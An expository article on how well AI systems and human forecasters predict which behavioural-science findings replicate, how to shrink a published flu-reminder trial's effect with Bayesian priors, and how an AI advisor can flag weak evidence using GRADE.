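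People may also expect too many findings to hold up. Vu and Faridani found weak evidence that earlier prediction markets were too optimistic about replication. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, but the estimate was imprecise (range 0.07 to 0.69).

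SCORE's three automated systems were worse than its human participants at predicting which claims would replicate. One was a market of trading bots, and the other two analysed features of the papers and the structure of their arguments. According to the Center for Open Science, none was consistently effective. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* helps to explain why. Few replication results were available at the time, so the teams built the systems to predict how human experts would judge each claim. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well, but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

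Earlier work had looked more promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained statistical models on four replication projects and tested them on held-back studies from the same projects, which is easier than predicting a new kind of study. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* makes the same criticism of a later model, which learned from superficial features of papers, such as their wording. Its developers then applied it to more than 14,000 papers, many from journals and subfields very different from those in its training data.

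SCORE began in 2019, so the failure of its systems is weak evidence about current language models. But that failure does show that a system can look well calibrated against experts and still miss what a manager needs to know.

### Two simple rules to beat

An AI advisor that reads a whole paper should at least predict whether a finding will replicate better than a rule based only on the finding's p-value. Vu and Faridani compared their version of such a rule with prediction markets on 70 studies. The rule scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, where lower is better. The rule did better in experimental economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better on social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature* (0.190 against 0.217), and both scored 0.243 in psychology.

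The overall difference is too small to show that the rule is better. Still, the traders did no better than the rule, even though they could read the papers and may have known the field and the researchers' reputations. Either most of the useful information is in the p-value or people are bad at using the rest.

Simply predicting that every study will replicate can score about as well as a language model. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models answer the questions from 14 psychology studies as if they were participants. If a model's answers showed a study's effect, that counted as a prediction that the study would replicate. The headline result was an F1 score of 77% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were correct with the share of real successes that the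 model found. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so predicting success for all 14 would have scored 78%.

The simulations also produced some absurdly large effects. When the researchers used settings that made a model's answers more uniform, the small spread inflated the standardised effects, and the largest reached 21.6 SD. No effect in the human replications or the original studies exceeded 2 SD.

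### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The best evidence on newer systems comes from a competition the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams could use any automated method, including language models and other machine learning. For each claim, they received the wording of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could also get the papers. Nobody had published the replication outcomes, so a model could not have learned them in training.

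| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science reported in November 2025 that every team in round 1 did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. All of them beat random forecasts, but that is easy to do, because random numbers between 0 and 1 score a poor 0.33 or so on average. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the teams' results. The forecasts contained almost no information, since the claims rated in the top fifth replicated only four percentage points more often than those in the bottom fifth.

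The teams then received the round 1 outcomes as training data, and all 15 entrants in round 2 beat 0.25. About 78% of the claims in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* also reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated got a higher score than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2. That is below the 0.76 that people reached in SCORE, but they were judging different claims.

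Claims outside the extremes were harder to tell apart. The Center for Open Science found that scores clustered around 0.5 for failed claims and 0.6 for successful ones, with a large overlap. A manager comparing two reminders would often get similar scores for both. The Center wants models to consistently score below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research.

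Round 3 was more relevant to the flu manager because its claims came from the health behaviour replications. Only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25. The scores still ranked claims fairly well, with 61% of top-rated claims replicating and 29% of bottom-rated ones. Calibration got worse. The highest-scored claims replicated much less often than their scores implied, so an advisor with this fault would be most misleading when it sounded most certain.

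The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate like those of the first two rounds, which was up to nine percentage points too high. That error alone can't explain much. If otherwise calibrated forecasts are all nine points too high, the Brier score rises by only 0.09², or about 0.008. This could push a team from 0.245 to just over 0.25, but several teams had much higher scores. The change of subject may matter more. In round 2 the teams had trained on other SCORE claims, but in round 3 they faced a different project, much as the model that AI Snake Oil criticised did.

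With only 41 claims, chance could also account for some of the decline. And all these figures are for each team's best set of scores, of up to three, chosen after the outcomes were known. Someone using a forecasting tool has to choose the version in advance.

It is still unclear what the best teams did differently. The Center for Open Science requires every team to publish a description of its method after the competition, and planned a fuller analysis for autumn 2026. The descriptions matter for AI advice because a good score could come from a language model that spotted a flawed design or from a statistical model that mostly used p-values, and an ordinary chatbot might not have been trained on the data used for either.

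People and algorithms can also work together to predict which findings will replicate. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026) ran markets in which people traded alongside algorithms trained on 402 past replications. Each algorithm represented a past study and bet that similar claims would turn out the same way. The mixed markets generally did as well as or better than markets of algorithms alone, except in marketing and education. Each field had only five test claims, so one surprising replication could change its result.

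### A biology benchmark on weighing evidence

A chatbot that ranks findings well may still give poor probabilities. The clearest demonstration is *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), which covers biology rather than behavioural science. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model is given up to 16 results from related experiments, such as tests of similar drugs, but not the result of the direct test, and must estimate the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

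Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, the score from giving every hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. They tended to underestimate the chance that a hypothesis was true, whereas the error in round 3 of the replication challenge was overestimation. Telling models that half of the hypotheses were true improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse.

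Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3, a smaller open model, to do better. One version wrote a probability, and its reward fell as the squared gap between that probability and the actual outcome grew. This squared gap is the Brier score for a single forecast, so the model maximised its expected reward by giving the probability it had learned. Another version, trained on a different scoring rule, produced a number directly instead of writing it as text. It performed best, with a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820, although the versions that wrote their answers were better calibrated.

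Training on a scoring rule might work for replication forecasts too, but the gains may not transfer between fields. When the researchers trained the model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it stayed calibrated but lost its ability to rank hypotheses. It may have stayed calibrated only because half of the hypotheses were true in every area. Replication rates differ between fields, and a model trained on laboratory psychology might be poor at predicting which text reminders work.

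The models also changed their probabilities too much in response to individual results. Before training, one version of Qwen3 changed its probabilities about eight times as much as the evidence justified, measured in log-odds. The two frontier models made the same error to a lesser degree. One striking abstract about reminders could therefore shift the advice of an AI advisor with a search tool much too far.

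EDB-Bio also doesn't test whether a model can allow for results that nobody published, which an advisor on nudges would have to do.

### Recalling a failed replication or judging a new finding

An AI model may describe ego depletion as doubtful because it was trained on articles about the failed replication, and may still be unable to detect a similar weakness in a study that nobody has repeated. Recalling a known replication result can help a manager, but nobody has tried to replicate most published interventions, so an advisor has to judge those studies directly.

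A model can score much higher on a forecasting test if its training data included the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes an experiment with two copies of a model trained on the same documents, except that one copy's training data also included the outcomes of real forecasting questions. That copy scored higher the more often the outcomes appeared in its training data, and the gains were largest on hard questions. In a test of replication forecasts, the hard questions would be the surprising failures, which are also the ones people write about most.

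Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes the failure to models being unable to judge reliably which of their knowledge is too recent. Restricting a search tool to older pages isn't enough either. In *TEMPO* (2026), models were supposed to predict salaries, but a search with a strict date limit still returned details of contracts signed after the cutoff.

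The replication challenge used unpublished outcomes, so the success in round 2 can't have come from recalling the results. But such test material runs out as outcomes are published. SCORE's are now public, so a model trained after April 2026 may have them in its training data.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had a model reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for human analysts. This is impressive as a test of whether AI can carry out an analysis, but less encouraging as a way to find weak studies, because a checker that almost always agrees with the published paper rarely raises a warning. The human analysts' disagreements may have shown which conclusions depended on arbitrary choices.

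The model's results matched the papers' less often on effect size. Holtdirk and colleagues report that its estimate was within 0.05 SD of the published figure in 41% of studies, somewhat more often than the human analysts' estimates were. The model may have been biased towards analyses that supported the claim it was given, or may have memorised some of the published conclusions.

High scores on predicting published results can mislead in a similar way. PsyPost's *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* describes a test in which models picked out a study's real result 81% of the time, compared with 63% for specialists. The test measures whether a model can predict what researchers tend to report. If a literature is full of exaggerated findings, a model could predict them very well without ever identifying one as exaggerated.

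### Why a finding that replicates may not help

The manager also needs to know how large an effect is, which even a perfect forecast of replication would not show. Suppose a trial with two million patients in each group finds that a reworded text raises vaccination from 40.0% to 40.2%. If that estimate is right, a repeat of the same size would succeed about 98% of the time, but the new wording would lead to only 200 extra vaccinations per 100,000 patients. Now suppose that home visits truly raise vaccination from 40% to 45%, but were tested on only 200 patients per group. A repeat of that size would succeed only about 17% of the time, although visiting all 100,000 patients would lead to 5,000 extra vaccinations. An advisor that ranked the options by their chance of replicating would recommend the text over the home visits.

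A forecast's accuracy also depends on how the test defines a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* includes 13 definitions, and a score that is well calibrated for one can be far off for another. Other signs of quality are poor substitutes for a replication. The Center for Open Science reports that whether a result survived reanalysis of the same data was only modestly related to whether it replicated in new data.

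Researchers replicating a study usually try to match its methods, while a manager applying its finding changes the message, the patients and often the outcome. For example, no one could have told from the UCLA Health trial's p-value or sample size that similar texts would have no effect in Rhode Island.

### A test for intervention advice

A useful test would start with published findings about interventions that have since gone through a large field trial whose results are not yet public. Nudge units and health services run such trials regularly. For each finding, the model would get the original paper and a description of the new setting, then estimate the chance that the intervention raises the outcome by some minimum amount, such as one percentage point. This would test judgments of effect size and transfer to new settings as well as replication. Vivalt's forecasting study used a similar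 supply of new trials, but did not have models judge an earlier published claim.

The organisers should compare the models with a constant forecast of the average success rate, a rule based on the original p-value and sample size, and a group of people. They should also include some findings whose failures are already famous. If a model beat the p-value rule on these findings but not on the unpublished trials, its apparent judgement would mostly come from memory. Leaving one type of intervention, such as defaults, out of any training data would show whether the skill carries over to new kinds of study. Each team should enter a single set of forecasts.

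The test would need far more than 41 trials. Suppose half of the interventions succeed, and a well-calibrated model gives each one either a 28% or a 72% chance, for a Brier score of about 0.20. With 41 trials, the model would beat a constant forecast of 50% by a statistically significant margin only about a third of the time. Raising that share to 80% would take about 125 trials, and showing that the model was better than the p-value rule would take more.

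## How large an effect should an AI advisor promise?

An AI advisor can't wait for such a test before answering a manager who wants a number. Suppose the flu manager finds a trial in which a new kind of reminder raised vaccination by eight percentage points, with a standard error of three. The result is clearly significant, with a p-value of about 0.008. The advisor can shrink the estimate towards the typical effect of similar interventions, by an amount that depends on the trial's precision. Promising the full eight points would ignore what is known about other reminders, and applying a fixed discount would ignore how precise this trial is.

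### Combining a trial with what is typical

The trial's estimate, y, is 8, and its standard error, s, is 3. The true effects of similar interventions have an average, m, and a standard deviation, τ. For m, the manager can use the nudge units' 1.4 points. We assume for now that τ is 2, which would put about two thirds of similar interventions between −0.6 and 3.4 points. Statisticians call this distribution the prior because it describes what to expect before seeing the trial.

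If both distributions are normal and the true effect is θ, the probability of the trial's result is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)² / 2s²), and the prior probability of θ is proportional to exp(−(θ − m)² / 2τ²). By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ after seeing the trial is proportional to the product of the two. Completing the square in θ shows that the product is another normal curve, with

best estimate = m + w(y − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

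variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

Here w is 4/13, or 0.31, so the trial moves the estimate 31% of the way from 1.4 to 8, to 3.4 points. The standard deviation is 1.66, and an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, from 1.3 to 5.6. With 100,000 patients, the advisor should promise about 3,400 extra vaccinations instead of 8,000. If the trial had been much larger, with a standard error of 0.5, w would be 0.94 and the best estimate would be 7.6 points.

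### Replacing the assumed spread

The answer depends heavily on the spread. DellaVigna and Linos fitted a normal curve to the nudge units' effects and found a spread of 3.06 points between trials and 2.36 between nudges in the same trial. Variances add, so the total spread is √(3.06² + 2.36²), or about 3.9. This raises w to 0.62 and the best estimate to 5.5 points, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 8.6.

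A single normal curve fits those effects badly, because most are tiny and a few are large. DellaVigna and Linos got a much better fit with two curves, one for a narrow group centred on 0.34 points, with about 78% of trials, and one for a wide group centred on 5.10, with the other 22%. Using both curves as the prior leaves the manager's best estimate at 5.5, but widens the interval to between 0.3 and 10.6. The reminder now has a 70% chance of belonging to the wide group, with an effect of around 7.6 points, and a 30% chance of adding only about half a point.

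The wide group includes reminders to pay sewer bills and emails about automatic payment, which may have little bearing on flu vaccines. The comparison group also affects m. The nudge units' health nudges averaged 0.65 points, while their reminders and planning prompts on all topics averaged 2.56. A flu reminder belongs to both groups. With a spread of 2, the best estimate would be 2.9 points using the health nudges and 4.2 using the reminders.

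For a text message, the manager has good reason to prefer the lower estimates. The three vaccination megastudies tested 49 messages, and their average effects were between one and about two points. A prior centred on two points with a spread of one would reduce the eight-point result to 2.6. The wider priors are easier to defend for a phone call from a nurse, which is less like those messages.

If the manager has no trial at all, the advisor's estimate rests on the prior alone. A few large effects pull the average above the typical effect. Half of the nudge units' estimates were 0.5 points or less, and three quarters were 1.4 or less. The average is the right figure for an organisation planning many nudges, but a manager's single nudge will probably do less.

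### Why selection for significance needs no further correction

Cutting the 3.4 again for publication bias would be a mistake, even though the eight-point trial may have been published only because it was significant. Among 100,000 trials with a standard error of three, testing interventions whose true effects follow the prior with a spread of 2, about 2,100 will report an effect between 7.5 and 8.5 points. The true effects in those trials will average about 3.4. If journals reject every trial that isn't significant, which here means any estimate below 5.9, they will still publish all 2,100, so the average true effect in those trials will still be about 3.4.

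The statistician Philip Dawid pointed this out in 1994, and many statisticians find it hard to accept. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked it with a simulation. He repeatedly generated ten drugs with known true effects and a noisy measurement of each. In half of the runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the one with the highest measurement. The drugs picked for the highest measurement had higher measurements on average than those picked at random. But the lines relating true effects to measurements had almost identical slopes (0.19 and 0.20), so the expected true effect for any given measurement was about the same in both halves.

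This only works if the prior comes from trials that nobody selected. The journal trials averaged 8.7 points, and using that average as m, with a spread of 2, would raise the estimate from 8 to 8.5. Leaving out the prior is no safer, because that amounts to treating every effect size as equally plausible. In the formula, this means a very large τ, which leaves the estimate at 8. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) shows that a correction for selection is still necessary with such a prior.

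The result also assumes that the prior is known and that true effects are independent draws from it. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) argues that this independence explains the apparent immunity to selection. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, points out that a normal prior assumes a lot. Even 1,000 true effects, each measured perfectly, would show the prior's shape only fairly well, and nobody has data like that for reminders. If the average effect of a class of interventions is uncertain, results for other members of the class become informative. An advisor that knows the eight-point message was the best of 19 in a megastudy should therefore also use the results for the other 18, and expect a smaller effect from the best one if the others did nothing.

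Dawid warned in a comment on Senn's article that choosing what to study after seeing the data can make the answer far more sensitive to the prior. The manager's estimates for the same trial, which range from 2.6 to 5.5, are a mild example.

### Flexible analysis and invented data

Senn describes a case in which selection does matter. Someone takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports only the sample with the highest average. The prior can't correct for this, because all ten samples have the same true effect and the reported average is the highest only by chance.

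According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), the ordinary calculation is right if researchers drop an intervention when its trial fails and move on to a new one, but it needs a correction, sometimes a large one, if they keep testing the same intervention until they get a result they like. If the team behind the eight-point trial had kept repeating it until they found a significant increase, and published only that result, then with the spread of 2 the best estimate would fall from 3.4 points to 1.7, barely above the average nudge. If the team had instead run the trial exactly five times and reported the highest result, the best estimate would be about 3.0.

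Flexible analysis resembles these cases because it amounts to taking several looks at one intervention. An advisor can't calculate the exact correction, since the looks overlap by sharing the same participants and papers seldom report how many looks there were. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* acknowledges the same limit in its method, which fails if a researcher computes 20 results and reports only the largest. An advisor can apply the formula with more confidence to a trial whose main outcome and analysis the researchers registered in advance.

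Fabrication is worse, because whoever invents the data also chooses the standard error. The formula would shrink an invented effect of eight points with a standard error of 0.5 only to 7.6, because it has no term for the possibility that no trial took place. An advisor could add one by averaging the estimates for a real and an invented trial, weighted by the probability of each. If it put the chance of fabrication at 10% after seeing the result, the original estimate would become 0.9 × 3.4 + 0.1 × 1.4, or 3.2 points. This adjustment offers protection on average across many decisions, but it doesn't protect a manager who happens to rely on the invented trial.

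### Proposals for default shrinkage

Building a prior for every question takes work, so some statisticians want a standard one. Van Zwet and Gelman (2020), in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error*, express each study's true effect in units of its standard error. They estimate the distribution of these ratios across a large collection of studies and use it as the prior for any new study of the same broad type. Anyone can then shrink a published result using only the estimate and its standard error.

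One prior comes from 86 psychology replications from the Open Science Collaboration, and the other from 178 phase 3 medical trials, the large late-stage trials that companies run before seeking approval. If a psychology result only just reaches significance, its estimated effect should be divided by 1.7, and it has about a 9% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. For a medical trial, the divisor is 1.15 and the chance is 3%. The table applies both priors, and those from the nudge units, to the eight-point trial.

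| Source of the prior | Best estimate (points) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge units, assumed spread of 2 | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.6 |
| Nudge units, one fitted curve | 5.5 | 2.5 to 8.6 |
| Nudge units, two fitted curves | 5.5 | 0.3 to 10.6 |
| Psychology replications | 5.9 | 1.5 to 10.5 |
| Phase 3 medical trials | 7.0 | 3.3 to 10.6 |

Van Zwet and Gelman think the main difficulty is getting an unbiased collection of results, because a prior built from inflated ones would shrink estimates too little. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* offers a way round this. It takes 326,060 results from medical abstracts, discards those that aren't comfortably significant, and infers the missing ones from the distribution of the rest. For one infection control trial with an estimate 2.2 standard errors from zero, it recommends cutting the estimate by about a third.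 But the inference involves a lot of extrapolation. The estimated share of studies with at least 80% power is 9% to 11% under strong assumptions about the distribution of true effects, and 5% to 21% under almost none.

Another objection is that the default prior is centred on zero and treats benefit and harm as equally likely. This stops researchers from changing the answer by swapping the two groups they compare, but it ignores the fact that reminders rarely reduce vaccination. The method also handles new data inconsistently. If a team studies 100 people and later adds 300, updating the first answer with the new data gives a different result from analysing all 400 together, because the prior depends on the size of the study. Van Zwet and Gelman accept this as a drawback of having any default, and prefer more specific information where it exists.

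The most practical objection to shrinking estimates is that some interventions really are powerful. In *Meta-analysis with a single study*, van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) built a simulated copy of the trials in Cochrane, a large database of medical reviews. Shrinkage cut the mean squared error in estimating a trial's true effect from 0.14 to 0.08. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* likewise finds that default shrinkage beats the usual estimate on average, whether or not the trials are significant. But in the Cochrane simulation, shrinkage did worse than the raw estimate when the true effect was large, so an advisor should shrink the estimate from a small trial of automatic appointments towards the average for other defaults, not the average for letters.

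### Correcting the same exaggeration twice

An advisor that knows about the replication crisis can also reduce an estimate too much. In SCORE's replications, the typical effect was about 40% of its original size. Applying the same reduction to the already shrunken estimate of 3.4 points would give 1.4, the average for all nudges, as if the trial's result had been average.

The discount and the shrinkage are two estimates of the same exaggeration. Van Zwet and Gelman used only the results of the psychology replications, not the original effects, and concluded that a typical result should be divided by 1.5 to 2. That roughly matches the halving that the Open Science Collaboration measured directly. Someone who applied both corrections would adjust for the exaggeration twice, cutting a typical effect to between a quarter and a third of its published size.

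An advisor also shouldn't multiply a language model's forecast by 0.4 if the forecast is already nearly the right size, as the newest models' forecasts were in Vivalt's test. A three-point forecast from one of these models would correspond to a result of roughly 2.6 points. Multiplying it by 0.4 would give 1.2 points, and the manager would order about 1,400 doses too few. The 0.4 measures the gap between published estimates and replications, and a forecast made without copying a published estimate doesn't have that gap. If a forecasting method exaggerates, as GPT-4's simulated survey respondents did, the advisor should correct it using that method's own record.

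A forecast made before the model has seen the trial can replace the nudge units' average in the formula. If the model forecasts two points, with an 80% range from zero to four, the spread is about 1.6, and combining the forecast with the trial gives 3.3 points. But if the model found the trial in a search and raised its forecast because of it, combining the two would count the trial twice. An advisor with a search tool should therefore either make its forecast before searching or treat a forecast made after searching as the final answer.

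### From the trial's clinics to the manager's

The 3.4-point figure estimates the reminder's effect in the clinics that ran the trial. The reminder's average effect across all the places that might use it is a different quantity, and so is its effect in the manager's own clinics.

The spread of 2 comes partly from differences between interventions and partly from differences between settings that use the same intervention. Only what we learn from the trial about the intervention itself carries over to a new setting. Suppose each part accounts for half of the variance of 4. The estimate for a new setting is then 1.4 + (2/13) × 6.6, or 2.4 points.

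| Effect of the reminder | Best estimate (points) | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| In the trial's clinics | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.6 |
| On average across settings | 2.4 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| In the manager's clinics | 2.4 | 0.0 to 4.9 |

The best estimate for the manager's clinics is the same as for the average effect, but the interval is wider because those clinics may differ from the average. A bigger trial elsewhere would narrow the interval somewhat, but even if it measured the effect there perfectly, the manager's 80% interval would still be more than four points wide.

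The answer depends on the equal split, which is an assumption. If settings made no difference, the manager could expect the full 3.4 points. If differences between settings accounted for all the variation, the trial would not help predict the effect in the manager's clinics, and the estimate would return to 1.4. *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) warns that the assumed variation between settings needs especially strong support when there is only one study, because one study provides no information about that variation.

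Medicine has better data than behavioural science on how much effects vary between studies. Van Zwet and colleagues measured this variation in 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses. The typical spread was 0.16 SD, more than half the typical average effect (0.28 SD). In their simulated copy of the database, the usual 95% confidence interval from one trial contained the treatment's average effect only 82% of the time, and only 63% of the time if the trial was significant. Their intervals, which allowed for variation between studies, contained it 93% to 94% of the time. An advisor that presents a published confidence interval as the range for the manager's clinics is therefore likely to make the result look much more certain than it is.

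### When the size of the effect changes the decision

Suppose the reminder in the trial was a phone call from a nurse, costing £20 a patient. If calls add eight points, each extra vaccination costs £20 / 0.08, or £250. If they add 3.4 points, it costs about £588. A health service willing to pay up to £400 would approve the calls on the published figure but reject them on the shrunken one. If the shrunken figure is right, a service that believed the trial would spend £2 million calling all 100,000 patients and pay more for each extra vaccination than it was willing to.

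If each text reminder cost 5p, an extra vaccination would cost 63p if the effect were eight points and about £1.47 if it were 3.4. Even at a tenth of a point, it would cost only £50. The manager should send the text in any of these cases, unless it annoys patients enough to do harm. The exaggeration still matters when deciding how much vaccine to order, but an advisor shouldn't spend most of its answer disputing the size of the effect when that doesn't change whether to send the text.

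Inflation does the most damage to the comparison between the two options, because the evidence for them is unequally inflated. Suppose large trials show that texts add two points, and the small trial compared calls with no reminder. If these results are taken at face value, calls add six points more than texts, at about £333 for each extra vaccination. After shrinkage, calls add only 1.4 points more, at about £1,400 for each extra vaccination. An advisor that ranked interventions by their published effects would tend to favour expensive options that researchers have tested only in small trials.

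### When to recommend a trial first

If calls cost £20 a patient and a vaccination is worth £400, calls break even when they raise the vaccination rate by five percentage points. If the true effects of similar interventions have a spread of 2, there is a 17% chance that calls exceed five points, and the manager should turn them down. With the published spread of 3.9, the best estimate is 5.5 points and calls look worthwhile, though there is a 41% chance that they are not. The decision therefore depends on the spread, which nobody knows well for phone calls.

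A trial is most useful in this situation, and the manager can estimate its value. Each percentage point means 1,000 vaccinations, worth £400,000. Suppose the only choice is between calling everyone and calling nobody. With the smaller spread, knowing the true effect beforehand would be worth about £60,000 a season on average, because the manager would sometimes discover that calls were worth making after all. With the larger spread, it would be worth about £280,000, mostly because the manager would avoid calls that cost too much. A real trial would be worth somewhat less because it measures the effect imperfectly.

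A trial that called 4,000 randomly chosen patients and compared them with 4,000 others would cost £80,000, though the extra vaccinations would offset part of that. Its standard error would be about 1.1 points, compared with three in the published trial, and the result would apply to the manager's own patients. The main drawback is that postponing the full programme for a year would lose about £200,000 of expected benefit, if the larger spread is right. The trial is therefore hard to justify for a single season, but easy to justify for a programme that would run every autumn for several years.

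The advisor should tell the manager that the health service can send the texts now and leave out a random group to improve next year's order. It doesn't need to wait for a trial, since no plausible result would change the decision to send them. A clinic with 2,000 patients is too small to test phone calls on its own, as it was too small to test texts. The advisor should suggest that the clinic join a trial with neighbouring clinics or, failing that, spend the money on something with better evidence.

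## How should an AI advisor flag weak evidence?

Even a carefully shrunken estimate can mislead a manager who doesn't know what evidence it rests on. Many chatbots display the same notice that AI can make mistakes under all their advice, however well supported it is. A useful flag is specific to the claim and covers what researchers tested, on whom and how, whether anyone has repeated or retracted the work, how large an effect to expect, and what would change the advice.

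### Two answers to the flu manager

Suppose the manager asks whether to text 100,000 patients, 40% of whom normally get vaccinated, and what increase to expect. A search returns the three vaccination megastudies and a smaller trial in which a new kind of text added eight percentage points. An advisor that repeats the headline finding might write:

> Text reminders are a highly effective, evidence-based way to raise flu vaccination. A randomised trial found that a new reminder significantly increased uptake, by eight percentage points, so you could expect around 8,000 extra vaccinations. Results may vary, and you should consult an expert before making decisions.

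A calibrated answer is longer but still fits on a phone screen:

> I would send the texts and plan for about 2,300 extra vaccinations, with roughly an 80% chance of getting between 1,000 and 3,600. Three randomised American trials, with about 4.4 million people in total, found average increases of one to two percentage points. A trial of a new kind of text, with about 1,100 patients, found an increase of eight points. That trial probably overstates the effect, and a search found no replication or retraction of it. I would expect fewer extra vaccinations if your patients already get reminders or have ignored several invitations. Some of the extra patients would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy. You could check the estimate by leaving a random 10,000 patients without a text this year. I wouldn't pay for phone calls on this evidence.

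The most important difference between the calibrated answer and the headline answer is the estimated effect. The calibrated answer is based on the prior for vaccine texts, which is centred on two points with a spread of one, and on the assumption that half of the variance comes from differences between settings. The estimate for the manager's clinics is then 2 + 0.05 × 6, or 2.3 points. If that is right, a manager who believed the headline answer would order 5,700 doses too many.

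The range also helps a manager decide how many doses to order. One who worries about running out can buy enough for the top of the range and accept about 1,300 spare doses. The headline answer has no range, and "results may vary" doesn't help anyone choose between 1,300 spare doses and 13,000. The word "significantly" can also mislead a manager, who may take it to mean that the effect is large.

Both answers report the eight-point trial accurately, but only the calibrated one includes the number of patients, which lets the manager see why evidence from 4.4 million people should count for more than evidence from 1,100. Its sentences about earlier reminders and pharmacies describe when the estimate would be wrong. The manager can check those conditions, but an AI system without access to the clinics' records can't. The last sentence identifies the decision for which the weakness of the evidence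 matters, whereas "Consult an expert" leaves the manager to work that out alone.

### GRADE and its four levels

Medicine has a standard vocabulary for flagging weak evidence. GRADE, which Cochrane reviewers and many guideline panels use, rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and other designs start lower, as *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) explains. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as a high risk of bias, conflicting results, imprecision, suspected missing trials, or patients and outcomes that differ from the ones in question.

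The eight-point trial would start with a rating of high. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points, so reviewers would probably take off one level for imprecision, and perhaps another for suspected publication bias. Taking off both would leave the rating at low.

A rating is hard to interpret without the claim it applies to. In *GRADE Meets AI*, Gordon Guyatt (2026), one of GRADE's founders, lists the threshold among the choices a reviewer must make. On the earlier estimate of 3.4 points, there is a 98% chance that the reminder raises vaccination at all, but it probably adds less than the five points that would justify a £20 phone call. "Low certainty" could therefore be too harsh a label when a decision requires only some effect, and too generous when it requires five points.

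### How reliably models grade evidence

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews, along with the studies behind each conclusion. The models had to decide whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether the data were insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60% of the time. The models did worst when the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain, usually choosing a more definite answer. They were also less accurate when the evidence had a lower GRADE rating for certainty. Asking the models to first summarise each study's design and grade its evidence did not fix this.

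Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism, and the models' reluctance to answer "uncertain" supports that conclusion. Another of their results is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source agreed with the reviewers, compared with 41% when none did. But a source counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' answer from that source alone. A model that gets a question right from each source separately will usually get it right from all of them together.

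Models did worse in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), which tested whether 22 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, could grade the evidence behind short medical claims. Six gave no usable answers without being shown examples. The rest typically chose the correct grade out of four 22% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. A simple statistical model that used their internal activations scored 47%, which suggests that the language models had information about evidence strength that their answers didn't reflect.

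The 47% score is slightly below the 49% a model would have got by grading every claim "low". The correlations are better evidence. The true grade had a correlation of 0.34 with the activations and about zero with the stated grade. The task was also unusual, because the models saw only the claim, without any studies, and most of the grades came from ranking single trials by an automatic quality score. GRADE rates a whole body of evidence, as *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026) points out. An advisor should therefore never grade a finding from its wording alone, but the study doesn't show how well a model grades when it has the papers.

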